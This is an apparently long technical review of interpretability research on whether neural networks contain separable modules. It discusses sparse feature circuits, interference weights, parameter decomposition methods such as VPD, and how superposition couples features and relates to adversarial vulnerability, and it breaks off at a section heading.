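In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) started with a task and looked for the latents the model uses to perform it. They trained autoencoders on activations from throughout Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and studied how it matches a verb to its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated how much this preference would change if a latent took the value it has in a sentence about "the athletes", and included the latents with a large effect in the circuit.

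The autoencoders missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept these missing parts as extra units, called error nodes, and let them join the circuit too. They measured how much of the task a circuit $C$ explains by its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for the right verb. $M$ is the full model, $m(C)$ is the result when every unit outside the circuit $C$ is held at its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when all units are. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it.

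This comparison favors the latents, because an error node is an entire vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers, the model's performance suffered severely. The circuits that people can read also explain less. For sentences like the one about the athlete, the researchers interpreted a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, which means that about four-fifths of the model's performance on the task lies outside the circuit. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause in the middle, and the rest promote the matching verb form. Much of this circuit also handles phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars", which suggests that the model reuses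 that part.

The figure of 1,500 neurons is also out of date. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of the model's activations as a neuron, including coordinates with no activation function. Arora and colleagues measured neurons immediately after their activation function, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better estimate of each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, so their count is not directly comparable with the one for Pythia, but in that model neuron circuits were as small as latent circuits. The small size of a latent circuit is therefore weak evidence that features are a better place than neurons to look for modules.

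Marks and colleagues' better evidence for separable features comes from removing an unwanted ability. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers then deleted the latents that a person judged to be about gender. Agreement with profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. A comparison method that deleted neurons was less effective, with 75.5% agreement with profession and 73.2% with gender. Deleting the gender latents provides half of a double dissociation, and the other half would be to delete the profession latents and leave gender intact.

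### Why one prompt is not enough

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, so it doesn't show how one latent leads to another. A transcoder shows this better. It predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, using latents that are rarely active and can stand in for the neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the neurons of an 18-layer language model with 10 million of these latents produced a model that chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

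For a single prompt, they can do better by adding back the errors and holding fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The direct effects between latents are then linear, and the researchers can draw them as an attribution graph. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between the two latents. In one example, the model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the letters "DAG". The graph shows latents for the last three words of the name activating latents for their first letters, which then promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues checked such graphs by changing latents in the original model. The strength of influence in the graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of one latent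 on another.

Such a graph can look modular even if the network isn't. An inactive latent has $a_s=0$ and therefore no outgoing edges, so the graph leaves out every connection that the prompt doesn't use. Suppose one latent feeds a circuit for chess and a circuit for cooking, which are never active together. The graph for a chess prompt or a recipe shows only the circuit that prompt uses, so neither graph shows that changing the shared latent would affect both circuits. The weights $w_{s\to t}$ also depend on the prompt, because they include its attention patterns. The researchers also prune each graph to make it readable, which usually removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

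To find modules of the whole network, researchers need weights that don't depend on the prompt. The simplest is the virtual weight, the dot product of the direction one latent writes to and the direction another reads from. Ameisen and colleagues examined virtual weights for two-digit addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They kept only latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the connections between them made sense. For example, latents that detect the digits being added feed latents that represent the sum. Without such a restriction, virtual weights are often hard to interpret, because many of them are side effects of superposition.

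### Interference weights

When features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) demonstrate this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The model's task is to copy each feature, so each feature should connect only to itself. The virtual weights are the entries of $U=W^{\top}W$, which has one row and one column per feature, but whose rank is limited by the model's much smaller number of dimensions.

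Olah and colleagues used 100 features in 20 dimensions. If every feature has a weight of 1 to itself, the squares of all the entries in $U$ must add up to at least $100^2/20=500$. The features' weights to themselves contribute 100, so the 9,900 weights between different features, which should all be zero, must contribute at least 400. Their root-mean-square size is therefore at least 0.2. These interference weights are real connections in the network, but they don't help it with its task and often make it perform worse.

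In this model, a researcher could find the real connections by ignoring the small ones. That method fails in the second model of Olah and colleagues, which has 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its task is to apply a matrix made of eight separate blocks, with about 10% of the possible connections present inside each block, so the ideal network consists of eight independent modules. In the trained network, real weights and interference weights overlap in size, and no threshold separates them. The same seems to be true of a latent in the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, which responds to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Some of the latent's apparent interference weights are as large as its real ones.

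Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them. They could not find a version of the second model in which all the realistic properties lasted until training fully converged. The argument about squeezing many features through few dimensions still applies to any network with superposition, and only the sizes of the interference weights are in doubt.

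Interference makes the modularity score Q unreliable on a graph of features. Suppose we calculate Q for the second model, using the absolute size of each virtual weight as the strength of an edge. Without interference, eight equal modules have a Q of $1-\tfrac18=0.875$. If interference is spread evenly over all pairs of features, and the real connections have a share $r$ of the total strength, the same division into eight modules gives

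$$Q=0.875\,r$$

There are about 205 real connections, with an average target size of 0.5, so their total strength is about 100. If the other 16,000 or so connections have an average size of only 0.025, their total strength is about 400. Then $r$ is 0.2 and Q is about 0.18, even though the network's task splits into eight independent parts.

Interference can also raise Q. Suppose a network copies 100 features through 40 dimensions, storing them as 20 pentagons in perpendicular planes. No feature has any real connection to another. But each feature overlaps only with the other four in its pentagon, so the graph consists of 20 separate clusters and Q is 0.95. Comparing this graph with randomly rewired copies would make the clusters look even more convincing, since rewiring would break them up. The clusters exist, but they result from how training packed the features, not from features working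 together.

Researchers therefore need to judge connections by their effects. Olah and colleagues propose measuring how much deleting a single virtual weight changes the loss. This takes a lot of computation, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of latents, and some dictionaries have tens of millions of latents.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports such measurements for a one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, latents and outputs. In one example, from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the outputs promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only make predictions worse, but other parts of the model usually outweigh it. Helpful and harmful weights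 both occurred at every size, so a size threshold would not separate them in this model either. The largest weights were still a good guide for some latents. For example, one latent that responds to Chinese text had its strongest connections to pieces of Chinese characters.

The researchers got better results by ranking the weights by their average effect on the model's predictions. Deleting the 70% with the smallest effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Most of the weights with the largest effects were helpful, but some were harmful.

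Deleting 85% of the connections still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the model. So interference is not the only reason the graph is dense. The researchers suspect that a better set of units would need fewer connections.

The choice of dictionary could add connections. Suppose a model describes 1,000 foods by 50 attributes, such as sweetness and price. Some of its computations look up facts about particular foods, and others use an attribute. If the dictionary has one latent per food, a fact about bread needs a single connection, but a computation that uses price needs 1,000. If the dictionary has one latent per attribute, the computation that uses price is simple, but the fact about bread needs 50 connections. Neither dictionary makes both computations look simple, even if the model performs them independently. So even if researchers removed every interference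 weight, Q would still depend partly on which dictionary they trained.

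## Modules as pieces of the weights

Instead of training a dictionary of latents, parameter decomposition splits up the network's own weights. It treats all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes that vector as a sum of parameter components:

$$\theta=\theta_1+\theta_2+\dots+\theta_C$$

There are endless ways to do this, so the components also have to meet three conditions:

- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
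- Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, hardly changes the output on that input.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it involves few matrices and has a low rank. Without this condition, the whole network could count as a single component.

Subtracting a component always leaves a network of the original design, whereas a transcoder replaces the neurons with a wider layer of different units.

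### More pieces than dimensions

The simplest piece of a matrix is a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$. It measures how strong the input is along the direction $v$ and writes that amount along the direction $u$. The matrix that stores three colours in two dimensions is a sum of three such pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}(1\;0\;0)+\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12\\\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}(0\;1\;0)+\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}(0\;0\;1)$$

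The matrix has rank 2 but three pieces, one each for red, green and blue. On a purely green input, the red and blue pieces multiply zero, so we can remove either or both without changing the output. Subtracting the red piece also leaves the green and blue pieces unchanged. The matrix therefore has three independent parts as parameter components, even though three separate subspaces would not fit in two dimensions.

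### Why any combination has to be removable

A false decomposition could easily satisfy a weaker condition that only requires the network to work when we remove all the unneeded components together. Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional vector, so its matrix is the identity, and the training inputs are unit vectors at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The decomposition could give each input $x$ its own piece $xx^\top$, which maps $x$ to itself, and count only that piece as needed. The four pieces add up to twice the identity, so the decomposition would correct the sum with a fifth piece, the negative of the identity, which would never count as needed.

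On the input at 0°, the piece for that input gives the right answer, $(1,0)$, on its own. If the piece for 45° stays on as well, the output is $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which is too long and points the wrong way, so the decomposition fails the stricter condition. Without that condition, a large enough set of components could memorise the training data, one piece per input, without showing how the network works. Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders is a milder form of the same problem.

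The stricter condition also catches components that cancel each other. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both count as needed.

### Three versions of the method

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components, in 2025. Each component had as many numbers as the whole network had weights, so storing 100 components took 100 times as much memory as storing the network. For each input, they ran the network, used gradients to estimate how much each component had contributed, and ran the network again with only the top $k$ components. They trained the components to make the second run match the first, and penalized rank to keep each component simple.

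On three toy networks, the method largely recovered the mechanisms the researchers expected, such as a separate component for each feature in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. But it needed a lot of tuning, and some components mixed several mechanisms. Nobody would know the right value of $k$ for a real network, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-length vectors with rank-one pieces of single matrices, which they call subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. They also replaced the gradients with a learned prediction. For each input $x$, small auxiliary networks assign each subcomponent $c$ a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

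$$m_c=g_c(x)+\bigl(1-g_c(x)\bigr)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 gets a random strength. The network with these random strengths has to produce the original output, and a penalty pushes every importance towards 0. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high importance only if the output suffers when its strength varies.

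Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the expected mechanisms in all the toy networks from the 2025 work and in two others that the older method could barely handle. One of those two added an identity matrix to the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, and the other spread its mechanisms over more layers. But one of the older tests is weaker evidence than it seemed, because the expected mechanisms were the 100 ReLU functions of the disputed compressed-computation network.

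Random strengths were too weak a test for language models. If many supposedly unneeded subcomponents each shift the output a little, their effects mostly average out under random strengths, but a few combinations of strengths can add up to a large error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. During training, a second optimizer searches for the strengths $r_c$ that damage the output most, and the subcomponents are trained to preserve the output under these strengths as well as random ones.

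VPD also adds a penalty on subcomponents that the network needs often. Suppose eight circuits read from the same neuron and write to different ones, and only one of them runs at a time. Their connections add up to a single rank-one matrix, so counting needed subcomponents gives no reason to separate them. The added penalty is roughly $N\log_2(1+N)$ for a subcomponent that the network needs on $N$ tokens in a batch. It is 9,967 for one subcomponent with $N=1{,}000$ and 8,969 in total for two with $N=500$, so splitting lowers the penalty slightly.

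### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

The researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Most of these went unused, and only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. The model needed 205 of those, or about 2%, on an average token.

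The number of live subcomponents hardly depended on the number available. In runs with half, the same, twice and four times the original number available, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. The earlier figure of 9,972 used a different threshold. By contrast, transcoders trained on the same model, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, used nearly all of their latents at both sizes. The stable count suggests that VPD does not keep splitting mechanisms when more subcomponents are available.

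The pieces VPD finds vary between runs, even though their count is stable. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for whole subcomponents, compared with 0.01 before training. It was about 0.5 for the directions that subcomponents read from and write to. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 on the directions they write to.

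The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. For example, different pairs of rank-one pieces could describe a rank-two mechanism equally well. If so, grouping subcomponents into larger components should have made the runs agree much better, but the similarity rose only to 0.32. The grouping method was not carefully tuned, so this is weak evidence against the explanation.

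The model also had fewer live subcomponents than its matrices could have had without any superposition. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432, almost twice the number of live subcomponents. In the second layer, the four attention matrices had 15, 48, 226 and 97 live subcomponents, and the two matrices connected to the neurons had 462 between them, so no matrix had more than its maximum rank. VPD can separate more mechanisms than a matrix has dimensions, but the counts in this layer are not evidence that the model contains them. The count could be too low, since the researchers saw signs in some decompositions that one subcomponent was doing two unrelated jobs.

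### Jobs that cross attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head compares a query from the current token with a key from every earlier token, then copies information from the tokens whose keys match best. Most of the subcomponents in this model have substantial weights in several heads, although researchers usually treat heads as the units of an attention layer.

One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer together make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong, while removing any other query subcomponent in that layer had no distinguishable effect on it. The behaviour therefore depends on one small piece of the weights that spans multiple heads.

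Other pairs work only in certain contexts. One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there". It pairs with two overlapping key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds to "there", "here" and "it". The one that responds only to "it" can wrongly lead a verb to attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

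### Following one prediction

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, the researchers reduced the importance of each subcomponent as far as possible while keeping "her" likely. When they switched off everything that seemed unneeded, six subcomponents were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. These formed two pathways. In one, the first layer detects that "princess" is female, and attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost". The other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

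This circuit of six subcomponents is easy to read but leaves out most of the relevant computation. It can produce "her", but it does not suppress the pathways that would produce other words. When an adversary could choose the strengths of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Repeating the search with an adversary gave a circuit of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 in the same test.

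The same problem may affect other small circuits. Gao et al. and Marks et al. also looked for circuits that work when every other unit is held at a fixed value, and neither test covers arbitrary combinations of the missing units.

The circuit for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. It lacks the pathway that carries femaleness. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six main subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his", which suggests that "his" is the default. The model therefore seems to reuse one computation for pronouns and add a separate part for female subjects. The selection argument predicts this kind of reuse, although the researchers traced it in only one pair of sentences.

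### Changing the model by hand

If subcomponents are separate parts, changing one should have a limited and predictable effect. The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They changed the output direction of one of these subcomponents to promote the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

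They compared this edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples achieved the same effect and disturbed other predictions less. With only 10 examples, it disturbed predictions on nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed predictions on the rest of the data more. The researchers chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to specialise in them, so the result doesn't show how easy it would be to edit a typical ability.

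A member of the team later used the same decomposition to remove the model's ability to predict German. They first rescaled 16 subcomponents associated with German, but this often ruined the model's predictions of French, Spanish and Italian too. Most of these subcomponents, according to their automatic labels, responded to foreign text in general. Rescaling only the one labelled as specifically German reduced German prediction to chance and left English, French and Spanish mostly intact, but it still damaged Italian.

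That edit is better evidence of a separable part than a readable label is, because the researcher measured what else changed. It required only about four German tokens, compared with 32 for LoRA, although the decomposition had already used much more German. But the best setting gave the subcomponent a negative strength, which suppressed German and is a stronger intervention than ablation. A double dissociation would also require an edit that removes French and spares German.

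### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents in different matrices, so VPD has an optional step that groups them. It searches for the grouping that gives the shortest description of which components the model uses:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2k+\alpha r_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of components, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which the model needs component $i$, $r_i$ is the component's rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that researchers choose. The logarithm is the length needed to name a component, and $\alpha r_i$ is the length needed to describe its contents. Merging two components saves one name on each token where the model needs both, but adds unnecessary content on each token where it needs only one.

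Suppose the model needs two rank-one subcomponents equally often, and $q$ is the chance that it needs one when it needs the other. Merging them shortens the description if

$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{2\alpha}{\log_2k}$$

With 10,000 components and $\alpha=60$, for example, $q$ has to be above about 90%. In the language model, this procedure found a component for opening angle brackets with parts in two attention layers.

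The procedure only checks whether the model needs subcomponents on the same token, so a query and a key that always work together, but on different tokens, may end up in separate components. Subcomponents that the model always needs on the same token will end up in one component even if their functions are unrelated. The researchers mostly analysed individual subcomponents because these were already fairly easy to interpret, so the study provides little evidence about larger modules.

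### Different parts for different inputs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* assumes that networks are modular in the sense that distinct parts do different things on different inputs. This is a weak sense, because two such parts could still interfere with each other whenever both run. Decomposing a network by this standard can also miss parts that are fully independent but always in use.

The network that copies $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$ shows why. Its overall matrix is the identity, which is the sum of two rank-one pieces, either along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ or along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. If each input is usually zero, the first split is better, because the network usually needs at most one of its pieces. With the second split, it needs both pieces even when only one input is nonzero. If both inputs are always nonzero, the network needs two pieces either way, so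 VPD does not favor the split that matches the two jobs.

Kashtan and Alon's retina task has a similar structure, since both halves matter on every input. VPD could therefore fail to separate the modules that the selection argument was meant to explain. In the language model, the two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens had nonzero importance on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. If each subcomponent combines several jobs that are always active together, splitting the jobs apart would do little to improve the training objective.

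The model needs only 2% of its live subcomponents on each token, which supports the weak assumption. But VPD's training favours a small number, so the accuracy the model keeps when using only those subcomponents is more informative. With every subcomponent fully on, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with the original's 2.71. With only the needed subcomponents, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A few pieces per token account for much of the model's behaviour, but not all of it. Decomposing a network with shuffled weights, like the copies that Filan and colleagues used, would help show how much of the sparsity comes from the trained model rather than from VPD.

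Choosing which subcomponents to switch on could also perform part of the computation attributed to them. The auxiliary network that predicts importances is itself a transformer, and its dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. In principle, it could compute the right answer and switch on whichever subcomponents produce it. This is harder because the model must also work when unneeded subcomponents are on, so the result cannot depend on keeping them off. But the princess circuits show that selection can still distort a result. With only its 150 subcomponents on, the larger circuit gives "her" a probability of almost 1, well above the original model's 0.586.

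Sparse use is also weak evidence that the parts work independently. The researchers made a preliminary attempt to measure this for subcomponents that feed into the same neurons. They scored each pair by multiplying a measure of how much the two share neurons by a measure of how often both are important and strongly active on the same token. In the first layer, many high-scoring pairs belonged to the same component or included one of a small set of subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. That pattern would fit a network of modules connected by a few shared parts, but the scores do not measure how much these interactions change the output.

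### Removals that still break the model

If the decomposition fully met its conditions, no choice of strengths for the unneeded subcomponents would change the output much. The researchers tested this by giving the adversary more steps than it had in training. They measured the change in the output with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original model |
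|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Spreading the probability evenly over all 50,277 possible tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary had chosen strengths that made the model's predictions worse than this, even though it could fully control only subcomponents with an importance of 0 and had to use the same strengths for all 128 texts in a batch.

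This failure could mean that the decomposition is wrong, either because its subcomponents do not match the model's mechanisms or because its importances are too low. But a correct decomposition could also fail such a test if the mechanisms are in superposition. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add an error of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ to an output, with random signs. The errors mostly cancel, typically leaving a sum of about 0.3 in size. An adversary can remove the circuits with negative errors and keep the others, which raises the sum to about 5. Hand-built networks with packed circuits would be vulnerable to this even though each circuit has its own term in the weights.

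The researchers therefore don't aim for complete robustness, though they think the decomposition could be much more robust than it is. They suggest testing the removals someone would want to make in practice. An edit that removes knowledge of biology, for instance, is unlikely to be the one combination of removals that makes thousands of small errors add up. So two parts can be separable under ordinary edits without being strictly independent.

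### Whether mechanisms add up

All three methods assume that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues doubt that this is generally true. In their example, a network has to double two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the weights would sum to 4, which is too large. They suspect that a shared weight is sometimes closer to the largest weight any one mechanism needs than to the sum of those weights, though signs complicate this.

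The three colours show the same problem in more than one dimension. Doubling all of them takes the matrix $2I$, where $I$ is the identity. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the colours' directions, the natural pieces are $2v_iv_i^\top$, but these add up to $3I$. Multiplying each piece by two-thirds corrects the sum, but the red piece alone then multiplies red by only four-thirds, and doubling any colour takes all three pieces. No set of one piece per colour meets the conditions, so parameter decomposition would treat the doubling as one shared mechanism.

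Treating the matrix as a single component is reasonable here, because nobody can change it so that it triples red and still doubles green and blue. The network therefore has no separate part for doubling red. Olah and colleagues accept that a single component might be natural when features share a weight exactly, but they find this less convincing when features share weights only partly. Their example is their toy model with eight independent blocks, whose trained weights may not be a sum of eight separate mechanisms. If they are not, parameter decomposition would not recover the structure of the task.

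By contrast, the weights of the circuits packed by hand are a sum with one term per circuit. It is an open question which case trained networks resemble. The toy models on which parameter decomposition works best are weak evidence, since some of them have weights that divide cleanly among the mechanisms. The language model indirectly supports the assumption, because its subcomponents add up almost exactly to the original weights and many have recognisable roles. But given the failures under adversarial removal, some mechanisms may not add.

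### Larger models

The 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and the evidence so far from larger models is discouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), which proposes another form of parameter decomposition, reports that VPD gives uninterpretable components in larger models and that edits based on them work poorly. VPD has several settings that need tuning for each new model, and researchers introducing a competing method have less incentive to find the best ones. The negative result may therefore reflect a limit of VPD or of its training, and is not good evidence that larger models lack separable mechanisms.

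## How interference couples modules that look separate

Parts that interact weakly can look separate in most tests and still affect one another. Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, called systems made of such parts nearly decomposable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If temperatures start out uneven, the differences within each room disappear in a few hours, and during that time each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over several days, heat leaks between rooms until the whole building reaches one temperature.

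In a network with superposition, the leaks are interference. They can add up over the features present in one input, over layers (as in the packed circuits) or over a series of edits. Modules that share dimensions are therefore only partly independent, and how independent they are depends on how many leaks add up and whether they have the same sign.

### Typical and worst-case errors

Suppose a layer with activations $h$ stores each feature $i$ along a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and $a_i$ is the strength of the feature. Reading feature $j$ along its own direction gives

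$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is the interference. If the directions are random in $m$ dimensions, each overlap $v_j\cdot v_i$ averages zero and has a variance of $1/m$. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add. With $k$ other features present at strength 1, the interference has a variance of $k/m$ and a typical size of

$$\sqrt{k/m}$$

The errors stay this small because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. A single overlap has an average size of about $0.8/\sqrt m$, so if all $k$ have the same sign, the error is about $0.8\,k/\sqrt m$. The table compares the two cases for 1,000 dimensions, counting a feature as present if its readout is above ½.

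| Other features present | Typical error | Absent features misread as present, per million | Error if all overlaps have the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 6,200 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 57,000 | 2.5 |

When a module reads 100 features that are all absent, it almost never misreads one if 10 features are present elsewhere in the layer. If 40 are present, it misreads at least one on about 46% of inputs. So the module's independence depends on how many other features are present.

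The right-hand column describes the case where all 40 overlaps have the same sign, which makes an absent feature look fully present. Ordinary testing would probably miss this case even with a very large sample of inputs, because the chance that 40 random overlaps are all positive is about one in a trillion.

The width has to grow in proportion to $k$ to keep the typical error below a fixed limit. It has to grow with $k^2$ to keep the worst error below that limit, in line with the known bounds for linear readouts. By contrast, Shi and colleagues report that a decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of the activations can succeed with a width roughly proportional to $k$. Interference therefore doesn't necessarily destroy information, but a neuron in the next layer only applies weights and a ReLU, so it cannot carry out this search in one step.

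In the toy model, features that often occurred together took nearly perpendicular directions rather than random ones, which would make the typical error smaller than the formula predicts. This benefit applies only to combinations of features that occur in training.

Language models show some evidence of such errors. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some latents of a sparse autoencoder dropped out as prompts became more specific, which should add features without removing any. Pushing the activations along the directions of other latents also made active latents drop out, so interference plausibly contributes, but it did not fully explain how often latents dropped out with real prompts.

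### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Interference offers one way to construct such a change. Suppose a layer stores 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and the strength of every feature changes by 0.001. If the signs of the changes are random, the readout of a given feature typically shifts by 0.01. If each change has the same sign as that feature's overlap with the one being read, the shifts add up to about 2.5.

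Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy model by allowing changes of up to 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found the same trend with a different attack, except that vulnerability dipped when the network stored its features as opposite pairs, so vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

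Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a network that receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most. A matrix $W_e$ compresses the evidence into a narrow layer, and the network scores each class $c$ by reading along a direction $w_c$. To turn an answer of $a$ into $b$ with the smallest change, one should change the input in proportion to

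$$W_e^{\top}(w_b-w_a)$$

With superposition, this changes the evidence for classes unrelated to the decision as well as for $a$ and $b$. It would change only the evidence for $a$ and $b$ if the classes had perpendicular directions. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

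This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference between two scores is a linear function of the input in this network. The best attack therefore follows from the weights, and a competent search should find it. The results without superposition are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer while the correct answer stayed the same. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. In another test, they kept one class perpendicular to the rest, which shared dimensions. Attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class, so it was isolated in the strict sense.

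They also tested image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer, because it confined the activations to fewer dimensions.

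Attacks on the image classifiers still succeeded when they had a dimension for every class. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of vulnerability. A network's failure under attack is therefore weak evidence that its modules interfere with one another.

### Does training against attacks reduce superposition?

If interference makes networks vulnerable, training them on adversarial examples should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues found that it did in their toy model, but eliminating superposition required training on attacks 80% as large as the inputs. Gorton and Lewis also found fewer features per dimension after adversarial training, and in one comparison the average overlap was half as large.

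Gorton and Lewis could not measure overlaps between features in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because nobody has a list of its features. They instead trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of it and compared the reconstruction errors for the same number of active latents. The error was lower for versions trained to resist attacks, which they interpret as less superposition.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with a different measure. They calculated each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder and converted the shares into a number of effective features:

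$$F=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activity give an $F$ of 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

Training against attacks raised $F$ for easy tasks and wide networks, and lowered it for hard tasks and narrow ones. $F$ as much as doubled in networks that distinguished two classes, and fell by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. In a ResNet18 trained on small images, it fell in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

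These results conflict less than they seem to, because neither autoencoder measure records how much features overlap. $F$ rises whenever activity spreads more evenly over the latents, even if the layer has room to keep their directions perpendicular. Wide networks with easy tasks are most likely to have such room. Reconstruction error could fall because a network discards detail and its activations become simpler. A network could therefore gain features during adversarial training and still have less harmful interference. Among these results, researchers measured overlap directly only in the toy models, where adversarial training reduced it.

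### Editing one fact and changing another

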